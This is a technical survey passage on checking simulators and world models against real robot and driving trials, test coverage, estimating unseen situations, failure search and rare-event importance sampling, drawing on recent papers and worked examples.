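A policy that the simulator ranks correctly against every other policy adds nothing to the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Swapping two policies adds more when their real success rates are further apart, so a swap between policies at 90% and 88% adds very little, while a swap between policies at 90% and 40% adds a lot. If the simulator gives two policies the same score when one is really better, the formula counts the mistake only for the worse one.

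### SimFoundry's dish-stacking result

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds a simulated scene from a video of a real one. Generative models create the objects' shapes, and a vision-language model estimates their mass and friction. The researchers compared policies on seven tabletop tasks, with 25 trials per policy on each task. They gave each object the same range of starting positions in the simulator and in reality, but the exact positions did not always match. The results can therefore show whether success rates agree, but not whether individual trials do.

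In one task, a robot arm puts a bowl on a plate and then a cup in the bowl. The researchers tested three pretrained robot models that they had fine-tuned on 50 real demonstrations: π0.5 (which appeared in the DREAM study), its predecessor π0, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Real rate minus average (80) | Simulated rate minus average (32.7) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
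| π0 | 100% | 34% | 20 | 1.3 | 27 |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% | 20 | 31.3 | 627 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% | −40 | −32.7 | 1,307 |

The products add up to about 1,960. The squared differences from the average add up to 2,400 for the real rates and 2,051 for the simulated ones, so

r = 1,960 / √(2,400 × 2,051) = 0.88.

(A score of 34% is impossible in 25 trials, so that entry must come from a different number of trials or contain an error. Changing it to 32% or 36% would move r by less than 0.02.)

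The MMRV is zero because GR00T N1.6 came last in both settings and the other two tied in reality, so any difference between those two in simulation adds nothing to the score. A developer who used this simulator to decide which of the three to discard would have correctly discarded GR00T N1.6.

The simulator gives no usable estimate of the real success rates, however. Its figures were 66, 36 and 40 percentage points too low. Correcting them with a straight line doesn't help, because the best fit to the three results predicts a real success rate of 110% for π0.5. A simulated score of zero is especially uninformative. In a task of throwing away trash, π0 and GR00T N1.6 both scored zero in the simulator, but their real success rates were 20% and 0%.

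Three policies are also too few to establish much about the ranking. Two of them tied in the real trials, so the simulator only had to put GR00T N1.6 last, and a random order would do that one time in three. The usual confidence interval for a correlation depends on 1/√(N − 3), so it can't be computed for three policies. A correlation of 0.9 has a 95% interval of about 0.09 to 0.99 with five policies and 0.76 to 0.96 with 20.

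Ranawaka and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.911 and an average MMRV of 0.018 across all seven tasks. This is much better evidence than the dish-stacking result alone, although each task tests at most five policies, drawn from the same five. The table compares three of the tasks and also gives the average gap between real and simulated success rates.

| Task | Policies | r | MMRV | Average gap in success rate |
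|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes | 3 | 0.88 | 0 | 47 points |
| Put a marker in a cup | 5 | 0.995 | 0.008 | 2 points |
| Clear a table | 5 | 0.81 | 0.016 | 10 points |

The table-clearing task has the lowest correlation of the three, but its simulated success rates are far more accurate than those for dish stacking. To predict how often a robot will succeed, it helps to know the gap between simulated and real success rates as well as the correlation.

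The researchers also started the simulated robot partway through a task, for example with a drawer already open. On the three hardest tasks, this raised the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.95. But they compared these shortened simulated tasks with the full real tasks. An easier simulated task can offset a simulator that is too hard, so the higher correlation is weak evidence that the simulator had become more realistic.

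### When policies have trained in the simulator

The low simulated scores for dish stacking may have come partly from unfamiliar images, since the policies had trained on real demonstrations. When Ranawaka and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on both real and simulated demonstrations, its score in the simulator rose from 64% to 100%, while its real success rate stayed at 100%.

A policy's simulated score therefore depends on whether it has trained in that simulator, and this can reverse a ranking. In another task, the robot opens a drawer, puts a marker inside and closes the drawer. The table shows the results for two policies with three kinds of training data.

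| Policy | Training data | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Simulated | 16% | 4% |
| π0 | Real | 4% | 48% |
| π0 | Both | 40% | 80% |
| π0.5 | Simulated | 60% | 20% |
| π0.5 | Real | 20% | 60% |
| π0.5 | Both | 60% | 92% |

π0.5 trained only on simulated demonstrations scored three times as high in the simulator as π0.5 trained on real ones, but it succeeded a third as often on the real robot. Across these six policies, the correlation between simulated and real results is only 0.31. The main comparison for the same task gave 0.92, but it included only policies fine-tuned on real data. A high correlation within one group of policies doesn't mean that the simulator is reliable for comparing them with policies trained in it.

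### When two simulators disagree

Ranawaka and colleagues also ran their policies in PolaRiS, an earlier system for testing robot policies in reconstructed scenes. The table shows success rates for putting a cup in a bowl. GR00T N1.7 is a newer version of Nvidia's model, and DreamZero is a policy that also predicts future observations.

| Policy | Real | SimFoundry | PolaRiS |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 88% | 56% | 20% |
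| π0.5 | 100% | 92% | 36% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 68% | 40% | 76% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92% | 92% | 48% |
| DreamZero | 100% | 92% | 68% |
| Correlation with reality | | 0.91 | −0.40 |

GR00T N1.6 ranked last in both the real trials and SimFoundry, but first in PolaRiS. PolaRiS's correlation with the real trials averages 0.31 across six tasks and is undefined on the seventh, where every policy scored zero.

This comparison isn't entirely fair to PolaRiS. Its developers found that policies should first train briefly on its simulated data, but Ranawaka and colleagues, who developed a rival system, skipped that step because they wanted to test existing policies unchanged. They also built the PolaRiS scenes themselves, while their own scenes benefited from manual adjustment of the objects' positions.

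Even without real trials, a developer could have told from the two columns of simulated results that at least one simulator was wrong about GR00T N1.6. Developers of driving systems can use disagreement between simulators in the same way. If a car avoids a pedestrian in one simulator but hits the same pedestrian in another, that scene is a good candidate for a test on a closed track.

Agreement between simulators is more useful when their errors are independent. Suppose each of two simulators wrongly passes a car in 20% of the scenes where the real car would crash. If their errors are independent, both pass it in only 4% of those scenes, and they disagree in 32%. If they share all their errors, both pass it in 20% and they never disagree. Simulators often share components. For instance, SimFoundry and PolaRiS scenes can both run in Nvidia's Isaac simulators, so both can have the same friction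 errors from the PhysX engine.

### High agreement for a world model

World models need the same checks. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002 for their world model. They selected six policies from RoboArena, a public comparison of robot policies on real robots, and used the same 90 sessions for each. The world model predicted the video of each session from its first image and the policy's recorded actions, and GPT-5 judged from the predicted video whether the robot had succeeded.

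The 95% interval for this correlation runs from about 0.85 to 0.998, so the agreement is strong even with only six policies. But the test leaves out the interaction between policy and simulator, because the policy chose its actions by watching the real scene and never responded to the world model's predictions. The recorded actions may also reveal the outcome. For example, a robot that misses a cup often reaches for it again, so a second reach suggests that the first failed. And a developer who wants to test a new policy before putting it on a robot has no recorded actions to replay.

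In a closed-loop test, one wrong image can change the policy's action, and the simulated attempt may then diverge completely from the real one.

### How and where policies fail

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models in closed loop and compared the failures as well as the success rates. The largest comparison covers 20 tasks for two-armed robots and five policies, with 50 trials per policy on each task. It used RoboTwin, a conventional robot simulator, as the reference, so its results show how well world models reproduce another simulator. A separate part of the benchmark uses a real humanoid robot on two tasks.

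The researchers first ran the policies in RoboTwin a second time from the same starting scenes. The within-task correlation between the two sets of success rates averaged 0.94. The best world model reached 0.60, and the others ranged from −0.31 to 0.26.

Two experts labelled each failure as a planning error, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one. They also recorded the stage at which each attempt failed. On average, the rate of each error type in the world models was off by 16 to 34 percentage points, compared with 6 points in the repeated RoboTwin runs.

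The world models were even worse at showing where different policies fail. The correlation for failures at each stage was 0.90 between the two sets of RoboTwin runs, but it ranged from −0.12 to 0.10 for the world models. The model with the best success-rate correlation had a failure correlation of only 0.05.

One task was to arrange blocks by size. In RoboTwin, a policy called FastWAM failed while grasping the small block in 66% of attempts and while placing it in 16%. In a world model called DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would have tried to improve how the robot places the block, when the main problem was grasping it.

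Zhang and colleagues also tested how the world models respond to small changes in a scene. They moved, turned or resized an object in RoboTwin until they found two similar conditions in which a policy's success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They collected 60 such pairs and measured the success rates again with new random seeds, in case the first results were due to chance. Then they ran each policy ten times in each condition in every world model.

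In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95%), the world model understated the change. In the most striking case, a policy's success rate in RoboTwin fell from 100% to 0% when a bottle was rotated by 20 degrees. Four world models predicted the policy would do better, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

The 95% partly reflects the choice of pairs. The researchers looked for large changes, and a world model can't overstate a change from 100% to 0%. But the world models often got the direction wrong too. At best, they correctly predicted which condition was harder 69% of the time for changes in position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size, compared with 95% to 100% for the repeated RoboTwin runs. A predicted tie counted as wrong, so random guessing would score somewhat below 50%. The errors are most misleading when developers want to know how far they can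 change a scene before a policy fails.

### Why world models expect success

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, explain why a model can fit such data without learning what happens when an action goes wrong. Suppose each situation x in the data appears with only one action, π(x), and a model f(x, a) predicts the outcome from both. We can then construct a second model that ignores the action it receives:

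h(x) = f(x, π(x))

The two models make identical predictions on every recorded example, so they have the same training error. For instance, if every recorded robot closes its gripper when it reaches a cup, a model can learn that the cup rises next without learning that the closed gripper causes it to rise. It may then predict that the cup will rise even if the gripper stays open.

This argument shows that the data allow a model to ignore actions, but not that trained models do, so Xu and colleagues tested several released models. Before repair, one of them predicted success for about 80% of failing action sequences in LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated robot tasks.

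Their repair method, CureWM, starts with successful demonstrations. The researchers change the actions from a chosen moment on, for example by loosening the grip, tilting the wrist or letting go too early, and vary the size of the change. They then run the altered actions in a simulator or on a real robot. Some attempts still succeed, and the researchers add both successes and failures to the original data and continue training the model with its usual objective.

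The table compares the repaired model with one that received the same amount of extra training on the original data. In the last column, 0.5 means the model's scores are no better than chance at separating successful actions from failing ones, and 1 means successful actions always score higher.

| Test set and model | Failing actions predicted to succeed | Successful actions predicted to fail | Ability to tell them apart |
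|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal, original data | 80% | 31% | 0.50 |
| LIBERO-Goal, CureWM | 30% | 38% | 0.74 |
| LIBERO-10, original data | 2.5% | 99% | 0.48 |
| LIBERO-10, CureWM | 2.5% | 99% | 0.49 |

Before the repair, the model predicted failure for 20% of the failing actions and 31% of the successful ones on LIBERO-Goal, so its failure predictions were useless. After the repair, it predicted failure for 70% of the failing actions and 38% of the successful ones, which is an improvement, but it still wrongly rejects many successful actions. Three more training runs of the same method gave similar or somewhat weaker results. Across all four runs, the model predicted failure for 57% to 70% of the failing actions.

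On LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks, the model almost never predicted success for a failing action, but only because it predicted failure for nearly everything, so a developer who counted only its optimistic mistakes would have thought it excellent.

Adding failures to the training data can produce the same kind of pessimism. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues labelled all their altered demonstrations as failures, including 580 that had succeeded. The model's average score for successful actions fell to 0.15, compared with 0.58 with correct labels. In another experiment, they compared 140 failures made by altering demonstrations with 140 from a policy's own attempts. The altered demonstrations widened the average gap between the scores of successful and failing actions to 0.124, compared with only 0.014 for the policy's own failures. Altered demonstrations may be more useful because they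 show different actions from the same situation, but the two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures.

The method also worked on a real robot arm that picked up and placed a cup. The researchers compared each predicted final image with recordings of a success and a failure. For 30 action sequences that failed, the model's predictions looked more like the success in 27 cases after ordinary training on successful demonstrations, and in 10 after CureWM. Three people from outside the research team also judged the predictions for 15 of the sequences. By majority vote, they saw success in eight of the predictions made before the repair and in none made after it.

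The evidence comes from one robot and small samples, and a repair for cups did not clearly help with cubes. Most of the failing actions on LIBERO-Goal came from demonstrations in the model's original training data. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the repaired model ranks policies more accurately, so a developer would still need to repeat the comparison with real trials.

Other researchers train world models on altered actions without running those actions on a robot. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to recognise visible errors, such as a cup that rises although the gripper missed it, and used its scores as a reward. In 160 tests with altered actions, people saw errors in how the robot and objects interacted in 6% of the predicted videos, down from 48%. But nobody ran the test actions on a robot either, so the test measured only whether the videos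 were plausible. A video of a cup slipping can obey the laws of physics even if the real cup would have stayed in the gripper.

### Replacing one part of a driving simulator at a time

Comparing a complete simulator with a real car can reveal a reality gap without showing its cause. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) looked for the cause by replacing simulated parts with real ones in steps.

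| Test mode | What the driving system observes | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated camera images and depth readings | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Simulated camera images and depth readings | Real |
| Mixed reality | Real sensor data with simulated objects added | Real |
| Real world | Real sensor data | Real |

The real vehicle was a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor, driving on indoor tracks. Motion-capture cameras tracked its position 100 times a second so the simulator could show the scene from where the car was. In mixed reality, software drew simulated obstacles into the camera images and merged them with the depth readings, so the car could "hit" an obstacle without damage.

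The researchers tested two kinds of driving system. One used a neural network to turn camera images directly into steering and speed commands, and the other had separate components for detecting obstacles, planning a path and following it. They ran hundreds of tests in three scenarios, keeping the track layouts and obstacle positions the same in every mode. In one scenario, obstacles were on straight sections where the car had time to react. In another, they were on or just after a bend, and the third scenario used a different room with an unfamiliar background.

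Lambertenghi and colleagues report that full simulation understated how much the real car's behaviour varied. Using a real vehicle with simulated sensors made the motion more realistic but did not remove the errors in what the system observed. Those errors contributed more to the differences in driving than errors in the car's motion. Mixed reality came closest to the real tests and was the only substitute to reproduce the real failures.

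For these two systems, better sensor data would therefore help more than a better model of the car. That may not hold for a full-size car on a wet motorway, where tyre grip matters far more than it does for a model car indoors. The obstacles also stood still, so the study provides no evidence about how well simulators reproduce other drivers. Like hardware in the loop, mixed reality runs only in real time, so it suits a selection of drives rather than all of them.

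### Language models in place of users

Developers of customer-service agents and other conversational systems often have a language model play the user, because real users are expensive to recruit. To check this substitute, they can give the same agents the same tasks with simulated users and with real people, then compare success rates, rankings and the reasons conversations fail. Suppose an agent must ask three questions to complete a task. If simulated users answer each question clearly 98% of the time and real people do so 85% of the time, the agent gets all the information it needs in 94% of simulated conversations but only 61% of real ones. An agent that copes well with vague answers could then rank below a less careful one in the simulated test, although it would serve real people better.

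## Finding the situations that the tests leave out

Paired trials reveal errors only in situations that somebody thought to run, so they can't reveal gaps in coverage, such as a test set that leaves out snow. To find these gaps, developers need to compare their tests with a description of the situations the system could encounter.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Testers usually describe the operating conditions by dividing them into factors, such as weather, lighting and road type, and giving each factor a few values. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. At one minute per simulated drive, a single computer would take more than 18 years to run them all.

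Some combinations of factors in a driving scenario are impossible, such as changing lanes on a single-lane road. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) arranges the factors in a tree that excludes these combinations, then measures coverage as the share of possible combinations that appear in recorded drives. Three independent yes-or-no factors give 2³ = 8 combinations, so a team that has recorded only one combination has 12.5% coverage.

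Developers can save a lot of work by testing every pair of values instead of every combination. These four tests cover every pair for three factors with two values each.

| Test | Road | Light | Road user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Pedestrian |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Cyclist |
| 3 | Wet | Day | Cyclist |
| 4 | Wet | Night | Pedestrian |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs, but a car that fails only when it meets a cyclist on a wet road at night passes all four tests.

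With five values per factor, any two factors have 25 pairs of values. Each test can include only one of those pairs, so pairwise coverage needs at least 25 tests. Ten factors need somewhat more, because 25 tests are enough for six factors at most. NIST, the American standards institute, notes that the exact minimum is generally unknown. Any three factors have 125 combinations of values and any four have 625, so covering them all would take at least that many tests. Fifty tests would cover at most 40% of the three-factor combinations and 8% of the four-factor ones.

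How much pairwise tests miss depends on how many conditions it takes to trigger a failure. In ordinary software the number is usually small. NIST found that one or two parameters caused most of the failures it studied, and it has not seen a failure that needed more than six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused roughly 40% of failures in a web server. But pairwise tests would probably have missed a medical device fault described in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*. The fault appeared only when the device had administered a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged.

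This evidence may not carry over to a neural network that drives a car. "Rain" covers everything from drizzle to a cloudburst, and a policy may fail at only one intensity, whereas a file name is either too long or not. A pedestrian's timing can also matter more than any of the listed factors. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) points out that a fault may appear only when more factors combine than the tests cover, so testers usually add random tests.

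Testing combinations of factors can still find serious faults. *ComOpT* (2021) used this method on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and found situations where the car hit crossing pedestrians or could not make a simple right turn. Random tests might also have found such basic failures.

### Measuring how much of a program the tests check

A program's own code gives testers a ready-made list of things to cover. Line coverage is the share of lines that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes they exercise at each decision in the program. Suppose a shop takes 10% off orders of at least 100 euros:

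`price = total`

`if total >= 100: price = 0.9 * total`

A test with an order of 150 euros runs all of this code but tries only one of the two outcomes. Adding a test with an order of 50 euros completes the branch coverage. Neither test would fail if the programmer had typed `>` instead of `>=`, which would deny the discount on an order of exactly 100 euros. The tests could also reach full coverage without checking the price.

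Mutation testing checks whether the tests catch such mistakes. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change (a mutant), and runs the tests on every copy. If any test fails, the mutant is "killed", and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. In the example, only a test with an order of exactly 100 euros kills the mutant that replaces `>=` with `>`. The method is slow, since a one-minute test suite takes about 33 hours to run on 2,000 mutants one after another. Some changes also have no effect on what the program does, so no test can kill those mutants.

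Both measures are only rough guides to how many faults a suite will find. In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs. Larger suites had higher coverage and killed more mutants, but among suites of the same size, coverage had a low to moderate correlation with the number of mutants killed. Branch coverage was no better a guide than simpler coverage measures. The study used mutants in place of real faults, so its result also depends on how well mutants represent real faults.

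Just and colleagues examined that question in the same year using 357 real faults from five Java programs. For 73% of the faults, the tests that exposed the fault also killed mutants that the earlier tests had missed. Mutation scores were also a better guide to real faults than coverage. But in 2018, Papadakis and colleagues compared suites of equal size and found only weak correlations between mutation scores and the detection of real faults, although suites with high scores found significantly more faults.

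Low coverage is therefore a useful warning, because tests can't find a fault in code they never run, but high coverage is much weaker evidence that a suite is good. Neither coverage nor mutation testing detects missing code. The pandas patch that ignored one of the user's options had no code for that option, so the tests could have covered every line and killed every mutant without revealing the omission.

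### Estimating how much is still unseen

Developers can estimate how often something new will appear even if they don't know what it is. Suppose engineers have assigned each of 10,000 recorded drives to one situation type, and 120 types occurred exactly once. If s is the number of types seen once and n is the number of drives, the Good–Turing rule gives

chance that the next drive shows a new type ≈ s / n = 120 / 10,000 = 1.2%.

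*STADS* (2018) recounts that Alan Turing developed such estimates while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. We can see why the rule works by removing one drive from the collection and checking whether its type appears among the other 9,999. It won't if that type occurred only once. Repeating this for every drive gives 120 drives out of 10,000 whose type doesn't appear among the others.

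*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) shows that the estimate equals, on average, the true chance for a collection one drive smaller. A single estimate can be further off. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.62/n for n drives. For 10,000 drives, this means a typical error of 0.8 percentage points in the worst case, which is large compared with 1.2%.

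The rule assumes that the drives are independent and that the next drive comes from the same mix of situations. A move to a new city changes the mix, so the 1.2% applies only to another drive in the old city. Drives are not independent if, for example, 50 cars pass the same unusual roadworks in one morning. That type then occurs 50 times instead of once, so s excludes it and the collection looks more complete than it is.

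Mossel and Ohannessian explain that a long tail of rare types helps the rule rather than breaking it. With enough data, the estimate has a small relative error when the probabilities of rare types fall slowly. It can fail when they fall quickly, for instance when each type is half as likely as the one before. They construct two distributions of this kind that can produce identical samples, although the chance of a new type is 40% higher under one than under the other, so no estimator can be right about both. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, 2018) gives a simpler proof that no method works for every distribution.

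When the tail is long, more driving removes surprises very slowly. Suppose the second most common type is a quarter as likely as the first, the third a ninth as likely, and so on. The chance of a new type then falls with the square root of the number of drives. To reduce it from 1.2% to 0.12%, the engineers would need a million drives instead of 10,000. The estimate also doesn't account for how dangerous a type is. Most new types may be harmless, but one that occurs once in a million drives may kill somebody and hardly affect the 1.2%.

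The answer also depends on how finely engineers divide the situations. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to sort three-second scenes from German motorways into categories. They then estimated how many scenes a collection needs to be 95% certain of including every known category and one further category that makes up one in 1,000 scenes. The estimate was 3,853 scenes with 64 categories and 35,773 with 253. Their training set of 9,841 scenes would therefore count as complete with 64 categories but very incomplete with 253.

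Very rare categories probably explain most of the increase. A category that occurred once in those 9,841 scenes has an estimated probability of about one in 10,000. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 scenes to be 95% sure of seeing such a category. Coarser categories need less data but may group dissimilar scenes together. Roßberg and colleagues have no reliable way to choose the best number of categories.

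Software testers apply the Good–Turing rule to fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of inputs and watches for errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no input has triggered an error so far, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next one will, because an error would be something new. But this is the chance per generated input, and customers may type every day an input that the fuzzer produces once in a billion attempts.

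*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore applies the rule to reports from people who try software before its release. It divides the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of reports. The developers must keep duplicate reports, because merging them makes every defect seem to have occurred once and raises the estimate to 100%.

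Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the result an upper bound on the share of users who will meet an undiscovered defect, but it is too high only on average, not in every sample. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. Their model also treats every observation as an encounter with a defect, whereas most real users may meet none. Suppose 10,000 people try the software, 200 of them each report one defect, and 50 of those defects appear only once. The formula gives 50/200, or 25%, which estimates the share of future reports that will describe a new defect. The chance that a given user meets a new defect is closer to 50/10,000, or 0.5%.

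### Searching for failures

Engineers who know that 1.2% of drives will show something new still have to find out where the car will fail. To find failures faster than by testing situations at random, they can score each simulated drive by how close it came to a failure, for instance by the smallest distance between the car and a pedestrian, and look for situations that make the score worse.

Search-based testing often uses a genetic algorithm to find situations that the tests leave out. The software starts with random situations, each described by a list of numbers such as a pedestrian's speed and the moment they step into the road. It simulates them and keeps the ones that came closest to a collision. It then combines numbers from those situations, changes a few at random and repeats. A drive that missed a pedestrian by 30 centimetres is a much better starting point than one that missed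 by five metres, even though both passed the test.

The lecture slides *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) describe ways to make the search faster. One method finds the moments in a passed test when a collision seemed likely, cuts the test down to those moments, changes the traffic and runs it again. Another uses a trained model to predict whether a fast, crude simulator will agree with a slow, accurate one. It runs the fast simulator where the model predicts agreement with high confidence, and the slow one for the rest.

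A search also finds faults in the simulator, because anything that looks like a collision improves the score. In one comparison in Stocco's slides, 62% of the failures found using one simulator alone were valid, as were 46% of those found using another. When the search used both simulators, 99% were valid. However, a search that requires the simulators to agree may discard a real failure that only one of them can reproduce.

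The same kind of search works on language models. Stocco's slides describe STELLAR, which varies the content and style of a request to a car's voice assistant and adds errors such as missing words. In one example, a user asks for a restaurant that serves whale sharks, and the assistant offers a fish restaurant on Whale Street. STELLAR exposed up to 4.3 times as many failures as existing methods.

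Many failures that a search finds are too unlikely to matter. If a pedestrian sprints into the road, stops, turns round and lies down, a careful driver might hit them too. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failures instead. It trains a second policy to control the surroundings, such as the pedestrian's movements or the noise in the sensors. This policy earns a reward for causing a failure and loses some for every unlikely action. If p(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of action aₜ in state sₜ, it looks for the action sequence that

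maximises Σₜ log p(aₜ | sₜ), among sequences that end in a failure.

If one collision requires five movements with a probability of 0.1 each, and another requires five with a probability of 0.01 each, the natural logarithms of the probabilities sum to −11.5 and −23.0. The search therefore gives a higher score to the first collision, which is 100,000 times as likely.

Engineers can't work out a failure rate by counting the failures a search finds, even likely ones, because a search that runs twice as long may find twice as many variants of the same collision. If a search finds no failures, the car may be safe, or the search may have started in the wrong place.

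### Estimating how often a rare failure happens

Plain simulation can estimate a failure rate, but it needs an enormous number of runs when failures are rare. If the true failure probability is μ and the runs are independent, the standard error of the estimated rate, as a share of μ, is

relative error = √[(1 − μ) / (nμ)].

If a failure occurs once in a million runs, estimating its rate with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 million runs, which would contain about 100 failures.

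Importance sampling reduces the number by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary driving and q(x) its probability in the test, known as the proposal. The estimate from n runs is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [1 if run i fails, otherwise 0] × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

If a pedestrian steps out in one of every 1,000 ordinary drives but in half of the simulated ones, each simulated failure with such a pedestrian counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, of a failure. This weighting makes the estimated failure rate right on average, provided that the simulation can produce every failure that could happen in ordinary driving and that the engineers know how often each situation really occurs. If they assume that a pedestrian steps out in only one of every 2,000 drives, the estimated rate of these failures will be half what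 it should be.

Suppose an ideal proposal makes the one-in-a-million failure occur in 10% of runs and keeps the different ways of failing in their true proportions. Each failure then counts as 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001, of a failure. The relative error after n runs is √[(1 − 0.1)/(0.1n)], so 900 runs are enough to bring it down to 10%, instead of 100 million. About 90 of those 900 runs would fail.

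Building the ideal proposal requires already knowing where all the failures are, and a poor proposal can be worse than none. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that a proposal that covers only one of two kinds of failure can produce an underestimate that appears precise. Suppose X measures the crosswind in standard deviations from its average and follows a normal distribution. The car leaves its lane when X is at least 4 (a gale from the left) or at most −3.5 (a gale from the right). The engineers know only about the gale from the left, so they draw X from a normal distribution centred on 4.

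| | Failures per million drives |
|---|---|
| Gale from the left | 32 |
| Gale from the right | 233 |
| True total | 264 |
| Typical estimate from 10,000 runs | 32 |

(The total differs from the sum because of rounding.) The estimate is about an eighth of the true rate, but its apparent relative error is about 2%. The proposal produces a gale from the right about three times in 100 trillion runs, so the engineers will almost certainly never see one, and more runs would make them more confident without correcting the estimate. The method is still right on average because such a gale, if it did occur, would have an enormous weight that brought the average back up.

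Engineers can partly fix this by drawing some of the runs from the ordinary distribution. If a tenth of the 10,000 runs are ordinary, there is about a 21% chance that at least one of them includes a gale from the right. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes sampling from a combination of several distributions, one around the most likely failure in each dangerous region. This works if the engineers have found every such region.

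Arief and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. They train a classifier to draw a boundary around the known failures, deliberately too wide so that it includes every real failure, and then sample around the most likely points inside it. To guarantee the limit, they assume that if a situation causes a failure, every more extreme one does too. That is reasonable for wind, but it can be wrong for a pedestrian's timing. A pedestrian who steps out slightly late may be in the car's path, while one who steps out much later walks safely behind it.

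In 2023, Feng and colleagues combined importance sampling with a learned search in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*. They trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make a dangerous move and corrected the results for how rare such moves are. Most moments in ordinary traffic have no bearing on a crash and add noise to the training signal, so they removed these moments from the training data. They tested a real automated car on closed tracks among simulated vehicles, and reported that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. Because the method uses importance sampling, it relies on an accurate model of how people normally drive.

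A later paper, *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026), also concentrates learning on danger. It cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learned methods can expose failures. It proposes using risk fields, which measure danger throughout a drive, to give a learning system frequent guidance instead of a signal only in the rare event of a crash.

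### Coding agents as test-suite auditors

Coding agents can search for missing tests by reasoning about what a program should do. Xie, Xie and colleagues tried this in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (August 2026), using AtCoder, a programming competition website. They examined 20,375 programs that had passed the site's official tests for 106 problems. Each agent wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem. It saw only the problem statement and one correct solution, not the official tests or the programs being checked.

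Whenever a program gave an unexpected answer, the researchers had to establish that the program was wrong, not the new test. They took the expected answer from eight accepted solutions and checked it against a larger group of 80. They also had a language model write a checker for each problem, using only the problem statement, to reject inputs that the problem's rules forbid.

OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, raised reproducible suspicions about 729 programs. Comparison with the larger group of solutions ruled out 125 of them, and another 15 came from rounding differences. The remaining 589 programs, 2.9% of the sample, were wrong although the official tests had accepted them. Five agents together found 906 (4.4%). Input checks affected this total even more, removing 1,094 programs that had failed only on forbidden inputs. Human reviewers examined 203 of the final findings and overturned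 none.

The official tests were still slightly better overall. When the researchers reran them on programs that AtCoder had originally rejected, the official tests caught 93.6% of the logic errors, and the agents' tests caught 91.9% to 93.2%. The same number of random tests caught about 11 percentage points fewer than the official ones. The official tests also rejected 1,136 faulty programs that Codex's tests missed, so a harness that used both would catch more than either alone.

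Agents can also write tests when no official suite is available. On 41 recent problems from Codeforces, another competition website, an agent's tests caught 95.2% of 63 faulty programs, compared with 80.9% for the best existing method. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 to 33 percentage points. Xie and colleagues counted a program as faulty only if at least one of the methods had exposed it, so these percentages exclude faulty programs that every method missed. In a separate comparison, an agent that could run its code and revise its tests caught 90.3%, compared with 66.5% for the same model when it had to write everything in one reply.

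Competition problems are unusually easy to audit because they have exact answers and many accepted solutions. A typical GitHub issue has one reference fix and leaves details unspecified, so an auditor often has to judge whether an unexpected result is wrong. Xie and colleagues have not tried their method on tasks without accepted solutions. The same agents would probably find more false passes in repository tests, but the certification would be weaker.

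### What the description leaves out

All these methods depend on someone's description of what can happen. A search over a pedestrian's speed and timing can try a billion values and never produce a person carrying a large mirror across the road. An engineer could add mirrors to the simulator, but only after thinking of them. Similarly, an agent that audits a program against its problem statement can't find a requirement that the statement omits.

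*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) concludes that systematic methods can control this gap and make it more visible, but can't guarantee a complete description. Learning the categories from recordings helps only with what the recordings contain. Roßberg and colleagues used the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so a mattress on the motorway would appear in their data only as several cars changing lanes.

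## Estimating real performance from many simulated trials and few real ones

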